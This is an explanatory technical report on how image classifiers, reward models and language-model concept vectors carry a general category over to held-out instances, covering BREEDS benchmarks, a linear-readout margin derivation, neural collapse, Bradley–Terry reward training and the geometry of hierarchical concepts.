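# How classifiers and reward models apply a general category to instances they never saw in training

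## The question, the test and the terms

A classifier is a program that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of categories. It learns the categories from examples that people have labelled, usually with general terms such as "dog" or "harmful advice". A training set rarely covers everything that falls under such a label. Suppose every training photograph labelled "dog" shows either a poodle or a terrier, and someone then gives the trained classifier a photograph of a Dalmatian. The correct output is still "dog", but the labels don't guarantee that the classifier will produce it. *BREEDS* (Santurkar, Tsipras and Mądry, 2020) uses this example to explain its benchmarks for image classifiers.

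The same situation arises wherever a category stays fixed while its members keep changing. A species classifier for biodiversity monitoring receives pictures of newly catalogued species from families it already covers. A filter for harmful advice may learn from medical cases and then have to judge financial advice. Reward models, which score a language model's responses during its training, have to rank kinds of responses that no annotator compared.

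### Notation

In this report, x is the input, y is its category label and z is its instance, the specific kind that falls under the category. For the photograph of the Dalmatian, y is "dog" and z is "Dalmatian". The instance determines the category, since every Dalmatian is a dog, but the training data include only x and y. *No Subclass Left Behind* (Sohoni, Dunnmon and colleagues, 2022) uses this notation to study failures that average accuracy conceals. One of its cases is a well-known classifier of chest radiographs, which recognised collapsed lungs much less reliably when the patient had no chest drain. A drain is the usual treatment, so detection matters most for patients without one. The classifier had probably used the drain as a shortcut feature, one that predicts the label in training but is not what the label is meant to track.

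Sohoni and colleagues deal mainly with instances that are rare in the training data, whereas the Dalmatian is absent from it. Su, Julbe i Juanola and Hu (2026), in *Subtype Robustness Is Not Just Accuracy*, define this stricter setting by dividing all instances into a seen set S and an unseen set U with no overlap. Every category must have instances in both sets. Training uses only examples whose z lies in S, and the test for transfer uses only examples whose z lies in U. For "dog", S contains poodle and terrier and U contains Dalmatian, so Dalmatian is a held-out instance. The classifier has to label a Dalmatian as a dog but doesn't have to name the breed.

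The move from S to U is a distribution shift, a difference between the training data and the test data, but the possible answers stay the same. Zero-shot learning differs in that a system has to recognise a category that had no labelled examples, usually with the help of a description. Out-of-distribution detection is the task of flagging inputs that belong to none of a system's categories, whereas a Dalmatian does belong to one.

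### Why the labels leave the answer open

Suppose a classifier is trained to recognize dogs from photographs in which the only dogs are poodles and terriers. Two rules fit the training labels equally well: "has the feature that all dogs share" and "is a poodle or a terrier". Only the first would classify a Dalmatian as a dog.

If the only dogs in a training set are poodles and terriers, more photographs of them cannot guarantee that a classifier will label Dalmatians correctly. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) gives a short proof. Two people would label the training set identically even if one used "dog" in the ordinary sense and the other used it only for poodles and terriers. A learning procedure that receives only those data must produce the same classifier for both, so whatever the classifier does with Dalmatians is wrong by one labeller's standard. The proof assumes that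 new inputs could have any labels. Real categories are less arbitrary, since dogs resemble one another, so a learner with suitable built-in assumptions might still succeed even though the data alone cannot guarantee it.

Zhao also gives an example from addition modulo 5, where totals wrap round to 0 after 4. The three training items are 1 + 2 = 3, 1 + 4 = 0 and 3 + 4 = 2. A lookup table and the rule of addition both reproduce these items, but only the rule gives an answer for 2 + 4, which is 1. Small neural networks can move from the first kind of solution to the second during a single training run, which researchers call grokking. The network fits its training items early, stays poor on the remaining pairs for a long time and then becomes accurate on them, all with the same training set. Which solution the network reaches, and when, depends on factors like its architecture and weight decay,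 a penalty on large weights.

*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) calls a training procedure underspecified if it could return many different predictors with similar error on the training distribution. Those predictors can behave quite differently once the distribution changes. *Diversify and Disambiguate* (2022) points out that the usual safeguard, a validation set of fresh examples from the same source, does not distinguish between them, because they are all nearly optimal on that source. For example, if all the dogs in the training set were terriers, testing the classifier on a hundred new terriers would not show which rule for "dog" it follows.

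### Representations, readouts and probes

If the labels do not determine which rule the classifier learns, something else must, and one candidate is how the network encodes its inputs. The representation of an input x, written h(x), is the vector of activations that the network computes for x, commonly taken from one of its last layers. A linear readout is a weight vector w of the same length. Multiplying the two vectors entry by entry and adding the products gives a score, w·h(x), and the classifier labels x "dog" when the score is high enough. A readout transfers to Dalmatians to the extent that it relies on the common component, the part of the representation that all dogs share, rather than on the instance components that distinguish poodles from terriers.

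A linear probe is a linear readout that researchers train on a network's activations while leaving the network itself unchanged. It is useful here because researchers can keep the probe and the labels the same and change only the network. *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (2022) reports such a comparison on Living-17, a BREEDS task with 17 categories of animal. With good pretrained features, a probe correctly classified 96.5% of new pictures of seen kinds and 82.2% of pictures of held-out kinds. With features from a weaker pretrained network, the figures were 92% and 66%. The weaker features lowered accuracy by less than 5 points on seen kinds and by about 16 points on held-out kinds.

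The training method also affects performance on new instances. In the same experiments on the better features, fine-tuning, which adjusts the whole network along with the readout, reached 97.1% on the seen kinds but only 77.8% on the held-out ones. It did slightly better than the probe on the seen kinds but worse on the held-out ones. On the weaker features, fine-tuning did better than the probe on held-out kinds, at 71% against 66%, so leaving a network unchanged is not always safer.

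A more recent comparison concerns the training objective. Most classifiers are discriminative, meaning that training rewards them for using any feature that separates one category from another. A generative classifier instead models what the images in each category look like and picks the category that best accounts for the input. *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* (2025) describes generative classifiers trained from scratch on Living-17 and on Entity-30, a similar task with 30 categories. They were more accurate on the held-out kinds than discriminative models with equal accuracy on the seen kinds, clearly on Entity-30 and by a smaller margin on Living-17. The discriminative results came from the original BREEDS study, so the two groups of models differ in more than their objective.

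### Reward models and the Bradley–Terry loss

A reward model learns from comparisons. An annotator reads a prompt and two responses and marks the better one. By the custom of this literature x now stands for the prompt and y for a response, with y+ for the preferred response and y− for the rejected one. In the common design that Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, call an explicit reward model, a language model computes a representation of the prompt and response together, and a weight vector u turns it into a score:

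r(x, y) = u·h(x, y)

This reward head is a linear readout like any other. Unlike a probe, it normally learns together with the network beneath it.

Training minimises the Bradley–Terry loss, which takes its name from a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. For one pair the loss is

−ln σ(r(x, y+) − r(x, y−)), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)).

The function σ turns the difference in scores into the probability that the model assigns to the annotator's choice. Suppose the preferred response scores 2.0 and the rejected one 0.5. The difference is 1.5, which gives a probability of about 0.82 and a loss of about 0.20. Equal scores would give a probability of 0.5 and a loss of 0.69. If the scores were reversed, the probability would be 0.18 and the loss 1.70, and training would push the two scores towards the right order.

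A reward model's loss depends only on the difference between the scores of the two responses in a pair. Scores of 102.0 and 100.5 give the same loss as 2.0 and 0.5, so a single score has no absolute meaning. Researchers therefore measure ranking accuracy, the share of new pairs in which the preferred response gets the higher score, with ties counting as half.

The ambiguity in the dog example also arises here, but it is harder to see. In an example from Zhao, an annotator compares two answers to a medical question and prefers the more cautious one, which acknowledges uncertainty, to a shorter one that omits a critical caveat. The label does not record how much the caution mattered, or whether length mattered. A model that has learned to prefer longer answers and one that has learned to prefer answers with the necessary warnings may both fit many such pairs. For a reward model, the category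 is the quality that annotators were asked to judge, and the instances are the kinds of response in which that quality appears. For example, harmful medical advice and harmful financial advice are both instances of harmful advice.

### Three tests that are easily confused

Papers report all of the following as "generalisation", although a system can pass one and fail the next.

The ordinary test uses new examples of known instances. A classifier trained on photographs of poodles and terriers, for example, is tested on other photographs of poodles and terriers. A classifier that passes has not merely memorised its training photographs, but it may still lack the general category, for the reason already given.

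The Dalmatian test uses new instances of a known category, and the two rules for "dog" give different outputs on them. Accuracy can be much lower on held-out kinds than on new pictures of seen kinds. Su and colleagues trained a ResNet-50, a standard image network, from scratch on Living-17. It classified 89.2% of new pictures of seen kinds correctly, but only 56.8% of pictures of held-out kinds. Guessing among the 17 categories would give about 6%, so the categories did transfer to held-out kinds, though far from completely. Such results depend on which kinds are seen in training and which are held out. Recognizing a Dalmatian as a dog is easier for a classifier trained on a hundred other breeds than for one trained on two.

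New combinations of known attributes test compositional generalisation. Sohoni and colleagues describe each instance by a list of attributes, only some of which affect the label. In the Waterbirds dataset, the attributes are the type of bird and the type of background, and the label depends only on the bird. One can train a classifier on waterbirds over water and landbirds over land, then test it on a waterbird over land, where only the pairing is new. Success shows that the classifier can use the bird separately from its background, while failure suggests that it tied the label to the background. Sohoni and colleagues prove that, in a simple case with two attributes, a standard linear classifier's accuracy on the unusual combinations falls towards zero as their share of the training data does. Such a test doesn't show whether the classifier could cope with an attribute it had never encountered.

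The line between the last two tests depends on how one describes the input. A Dalmatian is a new instance if inputs are classed by breed. It is a new combination if it is described as a dog's shape with a spotted coat and the training data include both terriers and spotted cats. Results can be compared across studies only when each study lists the attributes its training data contained.

### Two senses of "unseen"

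For most current systems, a developer takes a network pretrained on a very large collection of images or text and trains it further on a comparatively small labelled dataset. The pretraining collection usually contains plenty of Dalmatians, many of them next to the word "dog". An instance held out of the labelled data may therefore not be new to the model.

In their main experiments, Su and colleagues start their networks from random weights and use no examples of the unseen kinds to learn the representation, train the classifier or choose between models. The Living-17 probe that scored 82.2% on held-out kinds, however, used features from a network pretrained with MoCo. That network had very probably already processed pictures of the held-out kinds, because MoCo ordinarily trains on ImageNet photographs without their labels, and Living-17 takes its animals from ImageNet.

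That exposure may explain part of what looks like transfer to new kinds. In a control experiment, Su and colleagues used a network pretrained on a part of ImageNet that did not include their held-out kinds. The gap in accuracy between seen and unseen kinds stayed essentially the same as for a network trained from scratch, about 30 points. On Living-17, the corresponding gap was 32 points from scratch and 14 with the pretrained probe. This comparison is only a hint, because the tasks and the pretraining methods differ.

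Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, examined this question directly, for styles of image instead of kinds of object. CLIP, a model that learns from images and their captions, had been remarkably accurate on sketches and paintings, and many researchers attributed this to transfer from photographs. Mayilvahanan and colleagues distinguish two ways a test can leak into pretraining: sample contamination, where the pretraining data contain the test images or near-duplicates, and domain contamination, where the data contain other images of the same sort. An earlier cleaning of the data had removed the near-duplicates but left at least 11 million sketches, paintings and similar images.

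They then trained CLIP on 57 million images that a filter had classified as natural photographs. On most test sets of sketches and paintings, this model was only about 40% as accurate as one trained on an equally large random sample of the web data. When they replaced 13 million of the photographs with non-photographic images, average accuracy on the cleaned test sets of this kind rose from 17.8% to 40.8%, and accuracy on photographs barely changed. So to make Dalmatians new to a model, one would have to remove all pictures of Dalmatians from the pretraining data, not just the test photographs.

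A strict test, in which the instance is also absent from pretraining, measures whether the labelled examples and the training procedure can produce the general category by themselves. With a pretrained model, the test measures only whether a label attached to poodles and terriers carries over to Dalmatians in a representation that may have been learned partly from Dalmatians. This narrower question is often the practical one for a harm detector or a reward model, since the underlying language model was trained on text about most kinds of harm before any labels were added. Success on this test is not evidence about kinds of harm that are also new to the language model. Failure is harder to attribute to missing information, because the language model may well have contained the information that the readout needed.

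## How a linear readout scores an instance it never saw

Suppose we train a linear readout on a network's fixed representations to separate dogs from cats. In a simple geometric model, we can calculate exactly how much weight the readout puts on the common component and how much on the instance components.

### The model and its solution

The training data contain one photograph of each of k dog breeds and k cat breeds. Each dog is represented by c + sᵢ and each cat by −c + tᵢ, where c is the common component of dogs and −c is that of cats. The signs are opposite because the origin lies halfway between the two categories. The instance components sᵢ and tᵢ distinguish the breeds. They all have squared length S and are orthogonal to one another and to c, so the inner product of any two of these vectors is zero.

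Many readouts would separate the dogs from the cats in these photographs. A standard choice is the maximum-margin readout, whose boundary lies as far as possible from the nearest training example. If the boundary has to pass through the origin, this readout is the shortest vector w that gives every dog a score of at least 1 and every cat a score of at most −1.

Any part of w that is orthogonal to c and to all the instance components would make w longer without changing a single training score, so w must be a combination of those vectors. The breeds are interchangeable in this problem, so each gets the same weight, with a minus sign for cats:

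w = a·c + b·(s₁ + … + sₖ) − b·(t₁ + … + tₖ)

Every dog in the training data then scores a|c|² + bS, and every cat scores the negative of that. The squared length of w is a²|c|² + 2kb²S. Making this as small as possible while the dogs' score stays at 1 gives a = 2kb. Up to a scaling factor, the readout is therefore

w = 2k·c + (s₁ + … + sₖ) − (t₁ + … + tₖ)

The common component gets 2k times the weight of any instance component, such as s₁, because it helps with all 2k photographs rather than just one.

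The Dalmatian's representation is c plus a new component, also of squared length S and orthogonal to everything in the training data. Since w contains nothing of that new component, the Dalmatian scores 2k|c|². A dog of a seen breed scores 2k|c|² + S. The Dalmatian's share of a seen dog's margin is

2k|c|² / (2k|c|² + S)

The table gives this share for |c|² = 1 and S = 9, so each instance component is three times as long as the common one. It also gives the distances from the boundary, which are the scores divided by the length of w.

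| Breeds per category (k) | Dalmatian's share of a seen dog's margin | Distance of a seen dog from the boundary | Distance of the Dalmatian from the boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.18 | 2.35 | 0.43 |
| 10 | 0.69 | 1.20 | 0.83 |
| 50 | 0.92 | 1.04 | 0.96 |

The Dalmatian falls on the correct side of the boundary even with one training breed (k = 1). Adding breeds moves it further from the boundary, so a bad photograph or an odd pose is less likely to push it across. It also moves the seen dogs closer to the boundary, because the readout can no longer rely as much on features peculiar to each breed. In this model, the margin on the seen dogs is largest when the margin on the Dalmatian is smallest, so a large margin on the training data is poor evidence of transfer.

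### More breeds or more photographs

To improve a dog classifier, one could add photographs of new breeds or more photographs of the same ones. Suppose there are m photographs of each breed, and each photograph adds its own orthogonal component of squared length N for details such as pose and lighting. The same derivation gives a score of 2km|c|² for the Dalmatian and 2km|c|² + mS for a new photograph of a seen breed. The ratio of these scores does not depend on m.

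With one breed per category and N = 9, a new photograph of the seen breed gets 55% of a training photograph's score when m = 1 and 99% when m = 100. The Dalmatian gets 18% of the new photograph's score in both cases. From 100 poodle photographs, the readout learns to ignore pose and lighting, because they vary between photographs. But every photograph contains the poodle component, so the readout can't learn to separate it from the common component.

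### When the score changes sign

So far the Dalmatian's new component has been orthogonal to everything in the training data. Suppose instead that its spots make it resemble one of the cats, such as a Bengal. Let ρ be the cosine of the angle between the Dalmatian's instance component and the Bengal's, so that ρ = 0 means no resemblance and ρ = 1 means that the two components coincide. The readout has a negative weight on the Bengal component, and the Dalmatian's score becomes proportional to

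2k|c|² − ρS

With one breed per category, the score turns negative once ρ exceeds 2/9, or about 0.22. At ρ = 0.5 it is −2.5, compared with 11 for the seen dog and −11 for the seen cat. With ten breeds per category, ρ would have to exceed 2.2, but a cosine cannot exceed 1. Five breeds are enough to rule out this error at these lengths.

This protection covers resemblance to a single cat breed, but a Dalmatian that overlapped by 0.3 with each of ten cat breeds would score 20 − 27 = −7. The cat components are orthogonal to one another, so no vector can overlap strongly with all of them. With 21 or more breeds per category, the score therefore stays positive however the overlap is spread.

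### What the result depends on

The most important assumption is that the Dalmatian has all of c. Here c is whatever the seen dogs share and the seen cats lack, which may include a shortcut feature. If every training dog stood on grass and every cat sat on a sofa, c would be the sum of an animal part g and a background part b. A Dalmatian on a sofa would have g − b in place of c, and its score would be proportional to 2k(|g|² − |b|²). If b is longer than g, the readout classifies the Dalmatian as a cat, and adding more breeds on grass does not help.

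Orthogonality also matters, because ten terrier breeds share features that a Dalmatian lacks, and the readout can use those features on all ten. They count for less than ten unrelated breeds would, so the effective k is usually smaller than the number of breeds listed.

Choosing the maximum-margin readout matters much less. Subtracting the average cat from the average dog gives the same direction, and gradient descent on the logistic loss, starting from zero weights, gives it at every step of training. The result also holds for a reward head on fixed representations. If each preferred response is c + sᵢ and its rejected partner is −c + tᵢ, the differences between partners add up to the same w, and a pair of new responses gets the same share of a seen pair's margin. Assuming equal lengths and equal numbers of breeds mainly keeps the algebra short.

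### Coarse and fine labels when the network learns too

In most training the network changes along with the readout, so the labels also shape c and the instance components. Hong, Cui and colleagues (2024), in *Why Fine-grained Labels in Pretraining Benefit Generalization?*, analyse a small network trained this way. Each input consists of many patches. In an easy sample, some patches contain the common feature of its category, such as the shape of a cat's ears, some contain the feature of its own instance, and others are only noise. A hard sample lacks the common feature, as a close-up of fur lacks the ears, and contains faint traces of the other category's common feature.

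The network trains only on easy samples, with either coarse labels ("dog") or fine ones ("poodle"). Hong and colleagues prove that with coarse labels, it makes almost no errors on new easy samples, but its error rate on hard ones stays substantial for any practical length of training. With fine labels, both error rates become small. These results apply to inputs with very many dimensions and require the number of instances per category to be neither very small nor extremely large.

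This happens because the network learns frequent features faster. With coarse labels, if a category has k instances, patches with its common feature are about k times as frequent as patches with the feature of any one instance, so the neurons that detect the common feature grow about k times as fast. Once those neurons fit the training labels, the loss is small and training does little to strengthen the others. With fine labels, an instance's own feature is about as frequent among its examples as the common one, so the neurons for both grow at similar speeds. The imbalance under coarse labels resembles the 2k-to-1 weighting of the linear readout, but it arises inside the network.

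The hard samples in this theory belong to instances that the network saw in training, so the theorems don't directly cover a Dalmatian, but they do suggest what to expect. Coarse labels strengthen the feature that a Dalmatian shares with other dogs, so a clear photograph of one should be close to an easy sample. Fine labels help when that shared feature isn't visible, but the network has no detector for features unique to Dalmatians. Fine labels would therefore help classify a close-up of a Dalmatian's coat only if some breed seen in training had a similar coat.

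Hong and colleagues also tested the effect of label detail on iNaturalist 2021, a large collection of photographs of living things. They pretrained image networks with labels at several levels of detail, then fine-tuned and tested them on 11 broad categories. Errors fell as the labels became finer, up to roughly a thousand classes, then rose. Randomly assigned labels did worst of the alternatives. Finer labels helped when they followed visible differences relevant to the broad categories and each fine class still had enough examples.

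A network trained only on fine labels can also learn general categories, and it tends to learn them first. In *Hypernym Bias*, Malashin, Yachnaya and Mullin (2025) trained several standard networks on the 1,000 classes of ImageNet and counted an answer as correct at the broad level if the predicted class belonged to the right broad category. Broad-level accuracy came close to its maximum in the early epochs, well before class-level accuracy did. Because broad categories are easier to guess, the comparison included random groupings of the same sizes. Their explanation, which agrees with the theory of Hong and colleagues, is that features shared by many classes occur more often, so the neurons that detect them train faster.

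### Whether instance differences survive

Classifiers that keep training after they stop making errors on the training data may show a pattern that researchers have observed and named neural collapse. The last-layer representations of all training examples with the same label move towards a single point, and the points for different labels move towards equal distances from one another.

Complete collapse removes the difference between poodles and terriers if both are labelled "dog". If the labels are breeds, it removes what the breeds have in common, because a poodle ends up as far from a terrier as from a Siamese cat. Malashin and colleagues describe collapse as the stage at which the layer loses information about how classes relate to each other.

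Collapse under the label "dog" is a fact about the training examples. It doesn't guarantee that a Dalmatian the network never saw will land on the same point as the training dogs, even though the formula gives a share of 1 when S = 0. A network that followed the rule "is a poodle or a terrier" could also map all its training dogs to one point.

Collapse is also far from complete on difficult tasks. *Reducing Class-Wise Performance Disparity via Margin Regularization* (2026) cites earlier measurements in which the ratio of within-class to between-class variation was around 0.0001 for handwritten digits but above 1 for a subset of ImageNet.

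A network whose representations have nearly collapsed into one cluster per class can still preserve finer differences between instances. In *Are Neurons Actually Collapsed?*, Yang, Steinhardt and Hu (2023) merged the ten classes of CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, into five arbitrary pairs, such as aeroplanes with dogs. They trained a ResNet-18 on the five merged labels until its representations formed five tight clusters, then used a clustering algorithm to find two smaller clusters within each. A linear probe trained on these smaller clusters reached over 93% accuracy on the original ten classes, about as good as a network trained on all ten labels. The smaller clusters were still there after 1,000 epochs.

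Aeroplanes and dogs have little in common, so one would expect them to stay separate. When Yang and colleagues used 20 natural categories instead, only similar instances merged. For example, bicycles and motorcycles mixed together but remained separate from buses and trains. The fine structure also depended on the network, appearing in ResNet and DenseNet models but not in VGG, an older design.

These results fit the linear model if we distinguish the length of an instance component from how easily a probe can recover it. A probe can recover even a very short component if there is little noise. But the share of the margin that reaches a new instance depends on length, so a small S can leave the breeds distinguishable while adding almost nothing to the score for "dog". Sohoni and colleagues add that, conversely, if a readout is more accurate on one instance than on another, their representations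 must differ, because identical representations would get identical scores. In their skin-lesion classifier, for example, benign lesions with and without a brightly coloured patch were separable, although the labels did not record patches.

Other training methods can erase differences between instances. In *Which Features are Learnt by Contrastive Learning?*, Xue, Joshi and colleagues (2023) study supervised contrastive training, which pulls together the representations of examples with the same label and pushes the others apart. Their model has two categories, dogs and cats, and the animals in each are either fluffy or not. They prove that some solutions with the lowest possible loss preserve the difference in fluffiness on new examples, but the one with the smallest weights loses it completely, so no linear readout can detect fluffiness better than chance. In their simulations, gradient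 descent separated all four groups early on, then merged the fluffy and non-fluffy animals within each category. Xue and colleagues attribute this to gradient descent's tendency to find simpler solutions.

*BioCLIP 2* (2025) describes an intermediate outcome in a model trained to match photographs of organisms with their taxonomic names. After extensive training, the variation within each species remained, but in directions orthogonal to the differences between species. This is close to what the linear model assumes. The paper attributes it to the taxonomic names, which encode the hierarchy of species, families and larger groups, whereas ordinary class labels don't show which classes are related.

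### Measuring the common component

None of these studies measures c directly, but a method from neuroscience comes closer. In *The geometry of abstraction in hippocampus and prefrontal cortex*, Bernardi, Benna and colleagues (2020) train a linear decoder on brain activity recorded under some conditions and test it under others. They call its accuracy cross-condition generalisation performance and average it over all ways of dividing the conditions. An ordinary decoder is trained on some trials from every condition and tested on the rest, like a dog classifier trained on poodles and terriers and tested on new photographs of the same breeds.

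The two measures can differ sharply. In the experiment, monkeys learned how to respond to each of four images, and from time to time the rules for all four changed without warning. The decoder had to identify which set of rules, or context, was in force. After an image appeared, an ordinary decoder could identify the context from activity in the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex with about 90% accuracy, but cross-condition accuracy was at chance. Just before neurons in the anterior cingulate cortex responded to an image, ordinary accuracy there was also about 90%, but cross-condition accuracy was about 80%.

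Without a common component (c = 0), the linear readout still separates every seen dog from every seen cat by their instance components, but it gives the unseen Dalmatian a score of exactly zero.

Bernardi and colleagues also compute a parallelism score, which compares the directions that separate two categories under different conditions. In the linear model, the direction from one cat breed to one dog breed is 2c + s₁ − t₁, and for another pair it is 2c + s₂ − t₂. The cosine of the angle between them is

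p = 2|c|² / (2|c|² + S)

This is the Dalmatian's share of the margin when k = 1. For larger k the share is kp / (1 + (k − 1)p), so p = 0.18 gives 0.69 at k = 10, as in the table. To the extent that the model holds, one could measure p on a few breeds and estimate how much adding more breeds would help.

Training a network on a label can create a common component for that label. In a simulation, Bernardi and colleagues trained a small network on handwritten digits from 1 to 8 to report whether each was odd or even, and whether it was above 4. There are 35 ways to divide eight digits into two groups of four, and an ordinary decoder could read all of them from the last hidden layer. Only the two trained divisions passed the cross-condition test. But the network had trained on all eight digits, so the held-out digits were new only to the decoder.

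A common component can also develop as an animal learns. Wójcik, Stroud and colleagues (2026), in *Learning shapes neural geometry in the primate prefrontal cortex*, taught two macaques that a blue or green cue determined which of two shapes would bring a reward. They then introduced pink and khaki cues with the same two roles. Over the following weeks, a decoder trained on blue against green became better at separating pink from khaki, until it did about as well as an ordinary decoder. The ordinary decoder's accuracy stayed level throughout, so the neural activity already carried the information, and learning aligned how it represented the two pairs of colours. Zeng and Wang (2026), in *Abstract representational geometry supports inference in large language models*, apply the same measures to language models.

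Cross-condition accuracy can also fall below chance. *Neural geometry in the human hippocampus enables generalization across spatial position* describes a decoder trained to tell from a person's neural activity whether that person's own position was on the left or right of a screen. The decoder was right 73% of the time when applied to the position of the prey the person had chosen, but only 32% of the time for the prey the person had not chosen. The second figure is far enough below 50% to show that the direction had reversed. The two figures average close to chance, so reporting only the average could hide both the transfer and the reversal.

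## How language models encode general and specific concepts

The linear readout calculation was based on the assumption that what all dogs share is orthogonal to what sets each breed apart. This assumption can be tested at scale in language models, because they have a vector for almost every common English word and dictionaries record which words fall under which others. In *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, Park, Choe and colleagues (2024) derived the orthogonality from a requirement on how a concept's vector should affect a model's output, then looked for it in more than 900 categories.

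### Word vectors and whitening

A language model predicts text one token at a time, where a token is a word or a piece of one. Its last layer turns the text so far, x, into a vector h(x). Each token y in the vocabulary also has a vector of the same length, γ(y), known as its unembedding vector. The inner product h(x)·γ(y) is the score of y as the next token, so every unembedding vector is a linear readout. Only differences between scores affect the predictions. For example, the log-odds of "owl" against "trout" are

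ln(P(owl) / P(trout)) = h(x)·(γ(owl) − γ(trout))

A language model's predictions don't determine the angles between its word vectors. Doubling every unembedding vector's component along some axis and halving h(x)'s component along the same axis would change the angles but leave every prediction the same. A claim that two concepts are orthogonal therefore needs a rule for choosing the space in which to measure angles.

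Park and colleagues choose whitening. They subtract the average unembedding vector and rescale the rest so that the vectors vary equally in all directions:

g(y) = Cov(γ)^(−1/2) (γ(y) − mean of γ)

If the vectors had a standard deviation of 10 along one axis and 1 along another, uncorrelated axis, whitening would divide the first coordinate by 10. The choice of whitening comes from earlier work on concepts that can vary independently, such as the language of a word and the sex of the person it refers to. The goal of that work was to find an inner product that makes the directions of such concepts orthogonal, and whitening estimates it.

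### From a list of words to a concept vector

Let v(animal) be the vector for the concept "animal". Adding it to h(x) should make animal words more likely without changing the relative odds of any two animal words. If it also made "dog" more likely relative to "cat", it would encode a mixture of "animal" and "dog".

Adding v(animal) to h(x) changes the log-odds of "dog" against "cat" by v(animal)·(g(dog) − g(cat)). This requirement means the change must be zero, so "dog," "cat," and every other animal word must have the same inner product with v(animal). By the same argument, all non-animal words share a second value, which a suitable choice of origin sets to zero.

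So far, each concept is only a direction, and directions without lengths cannot be added or subtracted. Park and colleagues give each concept a vector v, whose length is how far the vectors of the concept's members extend in that direction. The projection g(y)·v / |v|² is then 1 for every member of the category and 0 for every other word.

As a two-dimensional example, suppose that all bird words lie at (3, 4), all other animal words at (3, −2.25) and all remaining words at (0, 0). The vectors v(animal) = (3, 0) and v(bird) = (3, 4) then meet the requirements. The difference between them, v(bird) − v(animal) = (0, 4), refines "animal" to "bird" and is orthogonal to v(animal). Adding v(animal) to h(x) raises the score of every animal word by 9, so the score differences between birds and other animals stay the same.

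Park and colleagues prove that, whenever such vectors exist, v(animal) is orthogonal to the refinement v(bird) − v(animal), the direction that changes the odds of birds against other animals. If v(animal) had any component along that direction, adding v(animal) would change those odds too, which the requirement forbids. Therefore, v(animal) is also orthogonal to the difference between two of its subcategories, such as v(bird) − v(mammal). Theеxpression v(animal) − v(plant) is orthogonal to that difference too, so a readout along v(animal) − v(plant) gives birds and mammals the same score.

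Park and colleagues represent a set of alternatives, such as mammal, bird and fish, by the polytope whose corners are the members' vectors, here a triangle. The three corners cannot lie on one line if the model can raise the probability of fish without changing the odds of mammals against birds, because no movement along a line would do that. The triangle is perpendicular to v(animal) because all its corners have the same projection on that vector.

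This description is idealized. Park and colleagues expect training to produce word vectors that scatter closely around the required values rather than match them exactly.

### Words left out of the estimate

The categories came from WordNet, a database that arranges English words in a hierarchy of meanings. The word list for "animal" contains every word below it in the hierarchy, including plurals and capitalised forms. Park and colleagues kept the 593 noun categories and 364 verb categories that had at least 50 words in the vocabulary of Gemma-2B, a small language model from Google. They repeated the noun tests on Meta's LLaMA-3-8B and got largely similar results.

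A form of linear discriminant analysis estimated each concept vector by finding a direction along which the concept's members have a high average and a small spread. If the members vary equally in all directions, the result is the average of their vectors.

Park and colleagues estimated a vector for each category from a random 70% of its words, then projected the other 30% onto it. They tested on left-out words because a good fit to the words used in the estimate would not show that those words have anything in common. Gemma's vectors have 2,048 coordinates, and for almost any 35 vectors of that size, some direction gives all of them the same positive score. For most categories, the left-out words had an average projection near 1, while random words were near 0. When the researchers shuffled the vectors among the words and repeated the procedure, the average for the left-out words fell to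 about 0.

The model of common and instance components accounts for both results. If each word is c plus its own instance component and the concept vector is the average of n words, the words in the average have a mean projection of 1, and a left-out word has

n|c|² / (n|c|² + S)

This formula has the same form as the one for the Dalmatian's share of the margin, with n words in place of 2k photographs. With |c|² = 1, S = 9 and n = 35, the smallest training list in the experiment, it gives 0.80. Shuffling removes the common component, so c = 0 and the projection of the left-out words is 0. Projections near 1 are therefore good evidence of a common component that is also present in words left out of the estimate.

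Each word names a kind of thing, so "tiger" is a held-out instance if the estimate of "mammal" did not use it. The test is easier than it sounds because "tiger" may be in the training part while "tigers" is in the test part. A random split also leaves words from every branch of the category in the training part. A harder test would estimate "animal" without any bird words. Gemma had also learned from text that contains all of these words, so only their membership in the category was new to the estimate.

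Park and colleagues also computed how adding a concept vector to h(x) changes the log-odds between words. Adding the difference between the "animal" and "plant" vectors, scaled to length 1, raised the log-odds of an animal word against a plant word by 5.1 on average, which multiplies the odds by about 170. The log-odds of a reptile word against a mammal word changed by only −0.06 on average, but the changes had a standard deviation of 1.2, so the odds for a single pair of words often shifted by a factor of three. These changes are inner products of fixed vectors, so they are the same for every prompt. They follow from the geometry of the vectors and don't test what the model writes.

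### The dispute over orthogonality

In 2,048 dimensions, two random vectors are nearly orthogonal, with a cosine typically about 0.02 in magnitude. Whitening brings word vectors closer to this condition because it evens out the directions many of them share. One can therefore object that orthogonality would appear for any groups of words. The same objection applies to the polytopes, because the vectors of three random groups also form a triangle. Park and colleagues acknowledge that their definition covers unnatural sets such as "dog", "sandwich" and "running".

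The test measures the angle between v(bird) − v(animal) and v(animal) rather than comparing the two category vectors directly, so the simplest version of the objection fails. If the two category vectors were unrelated, with equal lengths and a right angle between them, the cosine would be −1/√2, or about −0.71. Park and colleagues found cosines close to 0 for real parents and far from 0 when they replaced the parent with a random category.

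A harder problem is that every bird word is also on the list for "animal", so the two estimates share data, and this overlap alone produces orthogonality. For example, one list could contain "dog", "sandwich" and "running", and a longer list could add "France", "scientist" and "diamond". If the six word vectors are orthogonal to one another and each has squared length d, the average of the short list has an inner product of d/6 with the average of the long list, which also has a squared length of d/6. The difference between the two averages is therefore orthogonal to the average of the long list, although neither list represents a category. In the experiment, shuffled vectors passed the test when the estimates used complete lists.

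Park and colleagues answered this by drawing a separate 70% sample for every category, so that a word in the sample for "bird" might be missing from the sample for "animal". The cosines stayed close to 0 with the real vectors but moved to about −0.2 with shuffled vectors. The shuffled value is close to the cosine of about −0.24 expected algebraically for separate samples when the word vectors are orthogonal and the parent's word list is twice as long as the child's.

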